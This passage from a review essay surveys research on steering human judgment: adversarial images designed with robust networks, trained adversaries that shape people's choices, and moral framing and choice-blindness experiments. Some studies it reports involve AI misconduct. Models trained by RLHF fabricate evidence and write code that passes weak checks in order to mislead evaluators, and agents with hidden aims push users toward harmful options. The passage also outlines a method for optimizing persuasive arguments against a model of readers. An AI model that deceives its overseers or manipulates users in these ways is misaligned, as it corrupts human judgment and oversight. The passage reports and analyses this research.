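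The researchers then froze the network and used it to alter new pictures. A picture in this experiment consists of 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1. Write *x* for the original picture and *δ* for the change to it. The gradient shows how the network's error on *x* + *δ* would respond to a tiny change in each number. The procedure takes a step of size *η* in the direction that increases the error, and if the total change has become too large, it shrinks the change back to the limit:

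δ ← shrink to limit ( δ + η × gradient of error at x + δ )

The procedure repeats this between 200 and 2,000 times, depending on the limit. To push the picture towards a chosen category rather than just away from its own, it measures the error against the chosen label and changes the picture to reduce that error.

They measured the size of a change as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the numbers. On this measure, an entirely black picture is about 388 from an entirely white one, and two ordinary photographs are typically about 130 apart. From tests with random changes, the researchers estimated that people's object recognition is stable up to a size of about 30. Spread evenly, a change of 30 would move every number by

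30 / √150,528 ≈ 0.077

which is about 20 levels on the scale of 0 to 255.

Finally, they tested the pictures on 119 people recruited online. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, and after a short blank screen the viewer chose from nine categories: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect.

Image changes designed using an ordinary network barely affected people's answers, as in earlier work. But when the researchers used a network trained to resist changes of up to 3, and allowed changes of up to 30, about 90% of answers no longer named the original category. When the researchers designed changes to make people see a particular category, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with roughly 11% by chance. The method also worked on photographs from the internet and social media, succeeding 55% of the time. Viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little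 difference.

As a comparison, Gaziv and colleagues blended each picture with real photographs from the target category, up to the same limit. This didn't make people any more likely to choose the target. Tests with random changes, ordinary networks and blending all wrongly suggested that human vision was stable under changes of this size. People were still somewhat harder to disrupt than machines, needing a change about twice as large as a second robust network did.

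Image changes made using robust networks also look different from those made using standard ones. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard, ANN-based brain models* (2025) used networks to predict activity in parts of the human visual system, then altered pictures to change the predicted response of an area that specialises in faces. With robust models, the altered pictures looked either more or less like a face, while attacks on standard models could produce meaningless noise. The paper proposes using these pictures in later experiments on people. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025), people recognised images generated from a robust network significantly more often than those from a standard one. This is probably because robust training removes the easy ways to fool a network, so an attacker has to change features that people also use.

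### How good are the surrogates?

More robustness doesn't always make a network a better surrogate. Gaziv and colleagues found that image changes made with networks trained against changes of up to 10 disrupted people less than same-sized changes made with networks trained against changes of up to 3. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, looked directly for the remaining differences between robust networks and people. They searched for images that two of four highly robust networks confidently classified differently, for example one as a lion and the other as a race car. Then 60 people sorted 1,008 of these images into the two categories the networks had chosen.

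Each network agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the images built to split it from another network. The average had to be 50%, because exactly one of the two networks agreed with the viewer on every image. One network could still have agreed with people nearly every time, but none did noticeably better than the others. The viewers weren't guessing, since the majority answer of the other people who saw an image predicted a person's answer at least 85% of the time. On images built to split two *other* networks, the four agreed with people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time. So each network seems to share much with human vision but also to have peculiarities that a search aimed at it will find.

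An attacker who searches only on a surrogate will therefore waste some effort on images that mislead only the surrogate, and may miss weaknesses that only people have. Reznik and colleagues mention a suggestion by the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte that individual viewers may have vulnerabilities peculiar to them, which stay hidden because it is so hard to run a search on a person. For this reason, Gaziv and his co-authors treat their figures as lower bounds.

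Fitting the surrogate to a single person can bring it closer to how that person sees. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, generated handwritten digits that people read differently, such as a figure halfway between a 3 and a 7. They first collected about 117,000 answers from 246 people. A network adjusted to one person's answers predicted that person about 5 points better than one adjusted to the whole group.

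They then had 18 people in the laboratory each read 500 digits, and tuned a network to each person. For a pair of participants, they generated new digits that one person's network classified as, for example, a 3 and the other's as a 7. One participant answered 3 and the other 7, in either order, about 3 percentage points more often than on the first set of digits. When they did split this way, the share of cases in which each person gave the answer intended for them rose by about 12 points. The effect is modest and the images were ambiguous by design, but the tuning used only 500 easy questions per person.

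*Visual Persuasion* (Cherep, M R and colleagues, 2026) shows how the benefit of a surrogate can run out. It studied choices with no correct answer: which product to buy, which house or hotel to prefer, and which job candidate to hire. An AI model compared versions of a picture and explained its preference, an image editor redrew the picture in response, and the winner went into the next round. The editor had to keep the same house or person but could change details such as the lighting, background and clothes. In pairwise comparisons, 154 people chose the original pictures about 30% of the time and the final ones 62% to 68% of the time.

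Most of that gain didn't require a search. A single request to make the picture more appealing raised the figure to between 56% and 62%, and only one of the three search methods reliably improved on that. When the researchers compared the methods' final pictures with each other, nine AI models chose one method's pictures only 13% to 31% of the time, while people chose them 51% of the time. The human sample was too small to detect slight differences, but it should have revealed a gap as large as the models'. After the first improvement, the search seems to have made the pictures more appealing mainly to the models.

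### Was the picture misperceived?

The main objection to the large effects is that the viewers may have been right. If an altered photograph of a dog looks like a frog to almost everyone, perhaps it has become a picture of a frog. Gaziv and colleagues count an answer as an error whenever it differs from the starting photograph's label, and they put "errors" in quotation marks. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) uses the term "invalid data" for attacked images that no longer fit their original label, and cites the experiment by Gaziv and colleagues as a sign that the problem occurs in detailed photographs. Its own test of people had only three participants, who worked with much smaller images.

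The objection has force because the size of a change in pixels or letters is a poor measure of how much it changes the meaning. Two short pen strokes can turn a handwritten 3 into an 8. Few pixels change, but someone who then reads an 8 has not been fooled. Adding the word "not" to a sentence is also a small change, and a reader who then takes the sentence to mean the opposite has not been fooled either.

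The failure of blending is only a partial answer. It shows that crudely blending a real frog into the picture, with the same total amount of change, doesn't make people see a frog. But a skilled cartoonist can suggest a frog in far fewer lines than a clumsy one, and we wouldn't call the result an illusion. Longer viewing also didn't help people recover the original category, at least up to 800 milliseconds. If the altered pictures were tricks that a longer look exposes, we might expect the effect to shrink with time.

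Elsayed and colleagues have a stronger basis for calling an answer wrong. They define a mistake as an answer that differs from the label people gave the clean picture, and they kept their changes small enough that a viewer with unlimited time would generally still give that label. They can therefore judge a hurried viewer's answer against the one the same viewer would give with more time. They also admit that this standard won't work for anyone who tries to fool people with unlimited time, because the unhurried judgment would then be under attack.

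In these experiments, larger effects came with weaker evidence that people had made mistakes. Elsayed and colleagues found fairly clear errors, but the effect was small and depended on showing the images only briefly. The omelette experiment had no time limit and made only tiny changes to the images, but neither omelette was a cat, so no answer was wrong. Gaziv and colleagues changed nearly every answer, but those answers are the hardest to call mistakes. None of the experiments led unhurried people to make clear errors at a high rate.

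The objection therefore refutes the claim that people *misperceive* most of these images. It doesn't refute the claim that an optimizer can steer what people report, using changes that would almost never arise at random. Cherep and colleagues face a similar difficulty in studying people's choices. They acknowledge that presentation is hard to separate from substance and that some of their edits added minor amenities, which could be a good reason to prefer a hotel room.

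### From pictures to moral judgments

The finding most likely to carry over to moral arguments is that how stable people appear depends on the surrogate, the model used to design the attack. With the same limit on the change, the same kind of viewer looked almost immune to attacks built with an ordinary network and highly susceptible to attacks built with a robust one. If researchers optimize moral arguments against a poor model of their readers and nobody changes their mind, they have learned little about whether arguments optimized against a better model would work. Those arguments might fail too, because small changes can shift what people see in a picture from one animal to another, but may not be enough to shift their views about euthanasia.

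The experiments differ from moral argument in several ways. A glimpse of 63 or 200 milliseconds leaves no time for Wei Dai's safeguard, in which intuition and deliberation check each other. The omelette experiment removed the time limit, but people had little to deliberate about. Participants also had to pick from the answers offered and couldn't say that the picture looked odd, whereas someone who hears an odd argument can say so or decline to give a verdict.

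A bigger difference is that the images have correct labels. The altered photograph was taken of a dog, but no comparable fact settles what Nora should have concluded about the ventilator.

Pictures are also unusually easy to attack because they are made of numbers, which can be changed by small amounts. An attacker can use the gradient to calculate how to adjust all 150,528 pixel values in a 224-by-224 color image at once. An attacker working with text has to replace whole words, which often changes the meaning of the sentence.

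That makes the search harder but doesn't rule it out. Reznik and colleagues used no gradients. They adjusted 130 numbers that controlled an image generator, testing 22 candidates at a time and refining the best for up to 500 rounds, or about 11,000 trials per image. Cherep and colleagues used written criticism in place of a gradient. Either approach could work with text if a model supplies the verdicts, since few people would read 11,000 versions of an argument. The viewers in these experiments also had no stake in whether an omelette looked more like a cat or a truck, while Nora had a firm view about ventilators before the conversation began.

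## Experiments in which a trained adversary steers people's choices

Unlike an altered photograph, which has one chance to mislead someone, a chat program like the one that talked to Nora can respond to each of her replies and use early messages to make later ones more persuasive. Testing this kind of influence requires a program that has learned to steer a series of choices. A few experiments have used one, though on much simpler choices than Nora's.

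### Training against a model of the player

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) began by recording people's choices in an ordinary version of a task and training a recurrent neural network to predict them. The network kept a short list of numbers summarising what had happened so far. After each trial, it updated the list using the person's last choice, the resulting reward and whatever was on the screen, then gave a probability for each possible next choice. The researchers adjusted the network until it gave high probabilities to the choices people had actually made.

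They then froze this surrogate and trained a second network, the adversary, by having it play against the surrogate. The adversary controlled what the surrogate saw or earned. In one task, it scored a point whenever the surrogate chose the researchers' target option. An early move can affect choices much later, so the training maximised the adversary's total score over the task. This took hundreds of thousands of training steps, far more than volunteers could supply.

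Finally, new people played against the trained adversary. In two of the three tasks, the surrogate tracked each person's choices and passed its summary to the adversary, which could then adapt to that person.

### Squares, symbols and trust

In the simplest task, people chose repeatedly between a square on the left and one on the right. They saw a smiley face if they had earned a cent and a sad face if they hadn't. Before each choice, the adversary set whether each square would pay. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each side over the whole task, so it couldn't just make the target side pay more often. Dezfouli and his co-authors fitted the surrogate to data from 484 people and tested the adversary on 157 others, who chose the target side 70% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% we would expect without steering.

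The adversary did this by timing the rewards. It tended to put them on the target side when the person was likely to choose it, and on the other side when the person was likely to miss them. In one simulation, the surrogate usually returned to the target after trying the other side and finding nothing. The adversary placed rewards on the other side on those turns, so they counted towards the 25 but went uncollected.

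Training the adversary on a different surrogate would have made people look much harder to steer. The researchers also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a standard rule that updates the estimated value of an option after each reward. That adversary got the Q-learner to choose the target 73% of the time, but got the model of people to do so only 58% of the time. The adversary trained on the model of people got 76% against that model and 55% against the Q-learner. As with the image networks, the attacks lost most of their effect on models they weren't designed for.

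In another task, people had to press the space bar when they saw a common symbol and do nothing when they saw a rare one. The rare symbol made up 10% of the 350 trials. The adversary could change only the order of the symbols, and it received no information about the person's responses. People made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The adversary placed more of the rare symbols towards the end, when people were more likely to make mistakes, but still spread them out, probably because a cluster would have made people more alert. The researchers excluded anyone with 32 or more errors, which may have hidden part of the effect.

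The remaining task was a trust game with ten rounds. In each round, a person received 20 units of money and could send some of it to a trustee, played by the adversary. The researchers tripled whatever the person sent, and the adversary could return 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the tripled amount. When the researchers trained it to earn as much as possible, it repaid generously in the early rounds, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random.

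The researchers also trained a trustee to make the two players' total earnings as equal as possible. This trustee too built trust with high early repayments, but then kept repaying in proportion to what people sent, and it narrowed the gap in earnings. The method steers people towards whatever goal the training rewards, so a well-meaning operator could use it too.

### Did the players reason badly?

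The people choosing squares could defend their choices. From what they could see, the target side probably did give rewards more often, because the adversary hid so many of the other side's rewards. Similarly, if someone told Nora nothing false but chose which patients she met, she might reason sensibly about those patients and still reach the wrong view about patients in general.

The square task came from a competition that Dan and Loewenstein (2019) launched in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* to test whether numerical models of choice steer people better than psychological rules of thumb. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) describe the winning algorithm in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*. They based it on a hunch that people like regular patterns and didn't fit a model of people. The algorithm rewarded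 every second choice of the target side, then every third, fourth and fifth, and it interrupted the pattern whenever the person tried the other side. With this algorithm, 262 people chose the target side 69.8% of the time.

Following the pattern cost people money. People who split their choices fairly evenly found 28 of the 50 rewards on average, compared with 24.6 for everyone else.

The two results can be compared only roughly because they come from different groups of people, but the trained adversary seems to have done no better than a good strategy devised by a person. It may be that 70% is close to the limit under these rules, or that the surrogate limited the adversary. Dezfouli and colleagues acknowledge that a surrogate may predict people poorly in situations unlike those in its data. Theirs may have learned little about how people respond to an unfolding pattern, in which case the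 search would have missed a weakness that a psychologist could guess.

### False explanations and hidden aims

*Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li and Yin, 2024) came closer to a moral question. Participants judged whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, whether someone earned more than $50,000, or whether a text was biased or toxic. An AI model gave them a recommendation and explained it with scores showing how much each fact or word had supposedly influenced it.

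The researchers fitted surrogate models to the decisions of 272 people, then used gradients to find scores that would push a person towards a decision the researchers had chosen. They didn't change the AI's recommendation, and the scores still had to support it. In the reoffending task, the researchers aimed to make people predict that Black defendants would reoffend and white defendants wouldn't.

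They tested the altered explanations on 310 new people. The gap between Black and white defendants in how often people wrongly predicted reoffending was significantly larger with the altered explanations than with standard ones. Decisions about income and biased texts also became less fair on one of the two measures, while the evidence for toxic texts was weaker. People rated the altered explanations about as useful and transparent as the standard ones, but each person saw only one kind and so could not compare them.

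Unfair predictions about defendants matter morally, but the participants were answering a factual question, not a moral one. The altered scores were also false, because they came from the search and not from the AI model they were supposed to explain. The experiment therefore shows that optimized misinformation can make people's decisions less fair, not that honest arguments can lead them to bad moral verdicts.

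In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and Liu, 2025), 233 people discussed financial or emotional decisions with an AI agent. In the financial decisions, 62.3% of people who talked to an agent with a hidden aim shifted towards harmful options, compared with 35.8% of those who talked to a neutral agent. In the emotional decisions, the figures were 42.3% and 12.8%. Giving the agent with a hidden aim established psychological tactics didn't increase the shift in either kind of decision. These agents followed a design and had not learned from people's reactions, so the results provide little evidence of how far an agent that searched for effective tactics could steer people's choices.

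### Training on human approval

A similar process can happen without anyone intending manipulation. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a language model's answers, and developers train a reward model to imitate those ratings. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Because the reward model stands in for the human judge, training can favour answers that win approval for bad reasons, as it can in debate.

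In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on two small language models. One answered two-choice questions about passages several thousand words long and argued for its answers. The 35 evaluators could read the passage but had only three minutes to decide. The correct answers came from people who had worked without a time limit, so the experiment compared hurried with unhurried human judgment, as Elsayed and colleagues did with images. The other model wrote computer programs, which ten students had ten minutes to check.

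Training increased approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved the models' accuracy. The table shows how often evaluators accepted wrong answers, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The increase in acceptance therefore can't be explained by a change in which questions the model failed.

| Task and source of the reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
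|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passage questions, general chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators tried at least as hard after the models were trained, using their full three minutes on the passages in both conditions and spending slightly longer on the programs. The trained question-answering model fabricated more convincing evidence, kept its arguments consistent and made subtler errors of reasoning. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the simple tests evaluators tended to run. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for being correct instead, the models' wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward, rather than training itself, caused the problem.

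This is the clearest evidence so far that optimizing for a human judge's approval can make the judge worse at judging. But much of the effect depends on haste and invented evidence. Each evaluator also heard only one side, whereas in a debate, an opponent could point out a fake quotation.

Later work suggests the problem will persist, but offers less direct evidence about evaluators' mistakes. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. On a test involving political topics, weasel words rose by about 9.8% and empty rhetoric by about 6.1%. Paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, rose by 4.1%. It is the most relevant of these to moral argument because a fact-checker wouldn't catch it. These figures measure misleading language, though, and a reader may see through it.

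In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) explain why reviewers might do worse as models improve. Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes and reviewers catch 90 of them. If training removes those 90, the model is much more accurate, but reviewers catch none of the ten mistakes that remain. The researchers, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, write about AI systems that do safety research. They expect the most trouble on tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Many moral questions probably fit that description, but the paper's case is theoretical and it reports no new experiment on reviewers.

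### What a moral version would need

None of these studies optimized arguments against people's measured moral responses. The tasks used by Dezfouli and colleagues were also very different from moral argument. Players made short, repetitive choices between options they had no firm views about beforehand, with only a little money at stake. In two of the tasks, the adversary controlled what people earned, whereas someone making a moral argument has to work with reasons.

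In a moral version of the experiment, researchers would collect people's verdicts before and after they read various arguments, then fit a surrogate model to predict the change. A program would search for the argument with the largest predicted effect among those of a fixed length that contain no false statements. New participants would then read that argument, a randomly chosen draft for the same conclusion, or a skilled human writer's best attempt. The success of the pattern-based algorithm shows why the test should include the human attempt.

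How much such a search could find depends on the surrogate. Suppose the drafts move people by 3 points on average, and their effects follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best-scoring of 10,000 drafts will typically score about 3.85 standard deviations above average on the surrogate. If the surrogate's scores have a correlation of *r* with the real effects, the expected effect on people is

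3 + *r* × 3.85 × 2

This is about 6.9 points with a correlation of 0.5, and only 3.8 with a correlation of 0.1. If attitudes have a standard deviation of 25 points, an experiment would need about 660 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the larger gain over a random draft, and about 16,500 per group for the smaller one. A modest experiment with a poor surrogate would probably detect no effect, even if people were vulnerable. Using a bell curve also rules out the rare 60-point message, which a real search might find.

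The hardest part is deciding what counts as an error. *When AI Persuades* (2026) sets out a study that counts high trust in a wrong AI answer as a successful attack, which requires knowing the right answer. A moral experiment could avoid this requirement by optimizing arguments for both verdicts. Suppose researchers randomly assign 200 people to two equal groups, one reading arguments for moving the ventilator and the other reading arguments for leaving it, and 80 people in each group agree with the argument they read. If *p* in every 100 people would favour moving it by their own considered standards, at least 80 − *p* people in the first group and *p* − 20 in the second have reached a verdict that conflicts with those standards. The total is at least 60 of the 200, whatever *p* is.

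This calculation assumes that the groups are alike and that each person has a considered verdict that the argument didn't create. Some philosophers doubt the second assumption. Ordinary arguments for each side would also produce some errors of this kind, so the relevant measure is how many more the search produces. The researchers could then run the consistency, reflection and disclosure checks from Nora's case to see who changes their mind.

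If the optimized arguments did no better than the random drafts, the researchers would still have to rule out a bad surrogate as the cause. For their own method, Dezfouli and colleagues suggest refitting the surrogate to people's responses to the failed attack and searching again. If several rounds brought no gain, even though the surrogate by then predicted people's responses well, that would be good evidence that honest arguments can't move people much further.

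## Laboratory manipulations of moral judgment by wording, order and false feedback

For decades, psychologists have tested moral judgment by keeping the facts of a case fixed, changing something that shouldn't matter, such as the wording, and comparing the verdicts. This is the consistency check from Nora's case, run on groups of people. The psychologists try one idea at a time, without a program to search for the best message.

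### One outcome, two descriptions

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the standard example in 1981. A disease is about to break out, and experts expect it to kill 600 people. One group of participants chose between two programmes for fighting it:

- Programme A will save 200 people.
- Programme B has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody.

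Another group had these options:

- Under programme C, 400 people will die.
- Under programme D, there is a one-in-three chance that nobody will die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 will.

Programmes A and C are the same, and so are B and D. Yet *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) recounts that 72% of the first group chose A and only 22% of the second group chose C. A change caused by how a case is presented, rather than by its facts, is called a framing effect.

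The groups contained different people, so we can't see which individuals would have switched with the wording. At least 50% would have, since 72 − 22 = 50. The true share could be higher, because some people may switch in the opposite direction, preferring the gamble when they read about lives saved. The results would be the same if 72% switched in the usual direction and 22% in the opposite one, so the wording could have determined as many as 94% of the choices, though that extreme is unlikely.

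### Do experts do better?

Some philosophers replied that findings about untrained people don't carry over to philosophers, an argument that Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* calls the expertise defence. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested it with cases that most philosophers know well. In the Switch case, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the Push case, the only way to save the five is to push a hiker with a heavy backpack into the boxcar's path.

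In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) changed only the order in which people read such cases. The order affected professional philosophers' verdicts about as much as other people's, and it also seemed to affect which principles the philosophers endorsed. The doctrine of double effect holds that killing someone as a means to saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. When the side-effect cases came first, 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% when they came second.

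Three years later, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tried to make the effect go away in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*. Their participants, 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects, rated each act from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). Switch got an average rating of 3.2 when it came first, but 4.2 when it followed Push or a similar case in which a trapdoor drops the victim. Push's average hardly changed, from 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 when it came second. As a result, 45% of people rated Push and Switch as equally bad if they saw Push first, but only 24% did if they saw Switch first.

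People seem to bring their less firm judgment closer to their firmer one. After condemning pushing the hiker, they notice that the switch also kills one person to save five, and judge it more harshly. But they still won't push the hiker after approving of the switch. It is reasonable to treat similar cases alike, or to decide that these two differ, but it is hard to defend doing one or the other depending on which case came first.

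Neither expertise nor reflection reduced the order effect. The researchers told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long on the boxcar cases, but the order affected them just as much. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion were no less affected by the order than the rest. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26% rated the two cases equally in one order and 56% in the other, compared with 42% and 52% of the remaining philosophers, although that difference between the groups could be due to chance. A minute or two of thought is a weak test of reflection, and the experiment didn't test the effect of longer study.

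The same people also answered problems modelled on the disease case. Among the philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the options were worded in terms of deaths, and 32% did when they were worded in terms of lives saved. For the other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%.

One defence of these answers is that the descriptions don't mean the same thing. A reader might take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400, in which case the certain programme sounds better in the first version. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt this explanation. All participants then answered a second problem with the opposite wording, and their choices were closer to an even split. If people had read the numbers as minimums, they should have done so the second time too.

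The effect on principles did not replicate for the doctrine of double effect, which philosophers in the later experiment endorsed at about the same rate in both orders (59% and 62%). But their view of a different principle, about harming someone face to face, did depend on whether they had seen the push or the trapdoor. Strong evidence therefore shows that irrelevant features can change experts' verdicts on particular cases, but there is only patchy evidence that they change experts' general beliefs. An adversary who wants to alter someone's values would need to change those general beliefs.

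### How many verdicts stay the same?

In *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, Demaree-Cotton (2014) used these experiments to defend moral intuition. She calculated the difference between the percentages of people who gave a verdict under each of two framings. If 88% judge a lie to a friend worse than a lie to a stranger in one order, and 66% do in the other, she counts 22% of verdicts as depending on the order and 78% as unaffected. Across the statistically significant effects, an average of 80% of verdicts stayed the same, ranging from 60% to 96%. She thought that might be reliable enough for a belief to count as justified, at least until someone raises a specific doubt.

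McDonald and her colleagues objected that this subtraction hides differences between people and between kinds of judgment. As in the disease problem, it also misses people who would switch in opposite directions, so 80% is best read as an upper limit on the share that stayed the same.

Their own meta-analysis pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants and covered only wordings that stress good or bad outcomes. In experiments that compared separate groups, the average effect was half a standard deviation. If opinion is evenly balanced overall and follows a bell curve, about 60% of people would favour an option under one wording and 40% under the other. This 20-percentage-point gap is close to Demaree-Cotton's figure, although she left out the disease problem because it asks for a choice and not explicitly for a moral judgment.

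The true effect is probably smaller. Small experiments that found small effects were suspiciously rare among published studies, and many results were right at the threshold for statistical significance. This suggests that weak results went unpublished, or that some researchers adjusted their analyses until the results were significant. When McDonald and colleagues added 93 hypothetical missing results to balance the record, the average effect fell from 0.50 to 0.22 standard deviations, or roughly 54% against 46%. A typical change of wording might then produce a net shift of about one verdict in eleven. Effects were about as large for students as for other people, and the difference between life-and-death cases and milder ones was not significant.

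Showing the same people both versions reveals more directly who switches. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) did this for four types of framing in *Moral framing effects within subjects* and concluded that the results strengthened the case against the reliability of some moral judgments. *Reliable but not home free?* (2016) points out that counting switches misses people who keep their verdict but become more or less confident in it. A persuader who gets several attempts could exploit a loss of confidence.

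Dabbagh's *Intuitions about moral relevance* discusses an experiment in which framing did not affect people's intuitions about which features of a case are morally relevant. This is encouraging for the consistency standard, which needs a list of details that don't matter morally. If the result holds generally, people's judgments about what should count may be steadier than their conclusions, and they could use those judgments to check their conclusions.

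### Defending an answer one never gave

In choice blindness, people fail to notice that someone has swapped what they chose for something else. In the first experiment, people picked the more attractive of two photographed faces, received the other photograph by sleight of hand, and explained why they had chosen it. They missed 87% of the swaps at the time, according to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*.

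Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried a similar trick on moral opinions. They stopped 160 people in a park and gave each a two-page survey on a clipboard. About half rated their agreement with general moral principles, and the rest rated their agreement with statements about current issues in Sweden, from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree).

Some of the statements on the first page were on a slip of paper, lightly glued over a printed set that said the opposite. When people folded the page behind the clipboard to reach the second page, the slip stuck to stronger glue on the back of the clipboard and came off. When they turned back to the first page, their ratings were unchanged, but two of the statements had been reversed. For example, someone who had strongly agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor email on a large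 scale now appeared to have strongly agreed that it should be permitted. The experimenter asked the person to read the statement aloud, checked that they agreed with it, and asked why.

People caught only about half of the reversals, even counting those who said afterwards that something had felt wrong. Most participants (69%) missed at least one of the two. Three raters who didn't know the speakers' original answers then read transcripts of the explanations. In at least one explanation, 53% of the participants argued for the opposite of their original view clearly enough that all three raters agreed.

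The missed reversals moved people's answers an average of 4.4 points along the scale, so the people who missed them had not all started out neutral. People caught more reversals of strong opinions, but they still missed 31% of them when their original answer was at the very end of the scale. Saying that they held strong moral opinions in general made no difference to how many they caught. Politically active people seemed to catch more, but only on the current issues.

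It is reasonable to trust one's own handwriting. Almost nobody suspected a trick, and those who noticed a problem assumed that they had misread the question. That explains why people accepted the answer, but not why they could defend it so fluently. Many of them may have had no settled view. Hall and colleagues resist this explanation because it would imply that about half of Swedes have no real position on the most visible moral issues of the day, but that might be true. Another possible explanation is that people had a settled view and still knew the best arguments against it, particularly on a question like surveillance.

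The trick depends on a false statement, which the persuader in Nora's case is not allowed to make. But the statement is only about what the person said earlier. Suppose the chat program falsely told Nora that last week she had called the hospital's rule too strict. If she believed it and explained why the rule was too strict, all the arguments would be her own, and a filter that checked the program's messages for bad arguments would find none.

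Hall and his colleagues explained the trick to everyone straight away, so they couldn't tell whether the new opinions would have lasted. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) tested this in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*. In their first experiment, 140 people used a tablet to mark their views on Swedish policy questions on a scale from 0 to 100. The tablet then moved two of the answers across the middle of the scale. Half the participants only had to confirm their answers, while the other half also had to explain them. Everyone rated the same questions again after a few minutes and after about a week.

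People again accepted about half of the false answers. A few minutes later, 73% of their new ratings on those questions were on the opposite side of the scale from their original view. A week later, 41% still were, compared with 12% for questions whose answers the tablet had not changed.

These figures overstate the effect, because people who accepted a false answer had been less sure of their original one, so their views might have shifted anyway. The tablet selected at random which answers to alter, so it is fairer to compare all the altered questions, including those where people caught the change, with all the unaltered ones. By that comparison, the false answers weakened people's original views by 12.8 points at first, and about 4.6 points of that remained after a week.

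Among the changes people accepted, the immediate shift was larger when they had explained the false answer. Strandberg and colleagues take this to mean that people persuaded themselves, and they report the same pattern in a second experiment with 232 people. But the evidence is weaker than it looks. In the first experiment, explaining made no significant difference when all the altered questions were included. People asked to explain also noticed somewhat more of the changes, so the changes they accepted may not be comparable to those accepted by the other participants.

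The subject matter also limits what we can conclude, because someone can change their mind about who should run Swedish schools without changing their basic values. With faces, the effect didn't last. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) found changed preferences, but Strandberg and his co-authors note that the changes had gone after a week.

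### Arguments that may deserve to work

Some experiments, unlike those that swap a slip of paper, give participants a reason to change their minds, so it is harder to call the change a mistake.

Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, studied people who strongly endorsed the utilitarian principle that we should do whatever has the best overall results. They gave these people a dilemma in which nearly everyone rejects the act that the principle requires. In a familiar dilemma of this type, a surgeon could save five patients by killing a healthy visitor for his organs. After a single dilemma, people believed the principle less, and the change lasted for several hours.

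Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good*, pushed people in the other direction, toward the greater good. They asked participants what they would want if they didn't know which person in a dilemma they would be. When participants then judged the ordinary version of the dilemma, they were more likely to favour the greater good than people who hadn't done the exercise. The effect appeared in a medical dilemma, rules for self-driving cars and a real choice between charities.

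Here is how the exercise might affect Nora. Say that the patient on the ventilator has a 30% chance of surviving with it, the second patient has a 70% chance, and neither can live without it. If Nora had an equal chance of being either patient, her chance of survival would be

leave the machine: ½ × 30% = 15%

move the machine: ½ × 70% = 35%

She would want the hospital to move the machine if she were behind the veil. This seems like a fair way to argue, because nothing is hidden and she can say exactly what changed her mind. She can also object that the sum leaves out the difference between taking a machine away from someone and not giving it to them, which was the point of her original rule.

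The counterexample is even easier to defend as a correction, because it reveals an existing conflict between a principle people accept and a verdict they also accept. It doesn't settle which of the two they should give up, but most people who lower their confidence in the principle would probably stand by the change if they learned the purpose of the experiment.

These two respectable methods push people in opposite directions on much the same question. A persuader who wants Nora to move the ventilator can offer her the veil, and one who wants her to leave it can tell her about the surgeon. Either way, she hears a sound consideration and learns something about her own commitments, but the persuader has chosen her conclusion. The manipulation, if there is any, is in what the persuader left out. An experiment that presents one argument to each group can't detect the omission, and neither can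 Nora if she examines only the argument in front of her.

### A famous effect that faded

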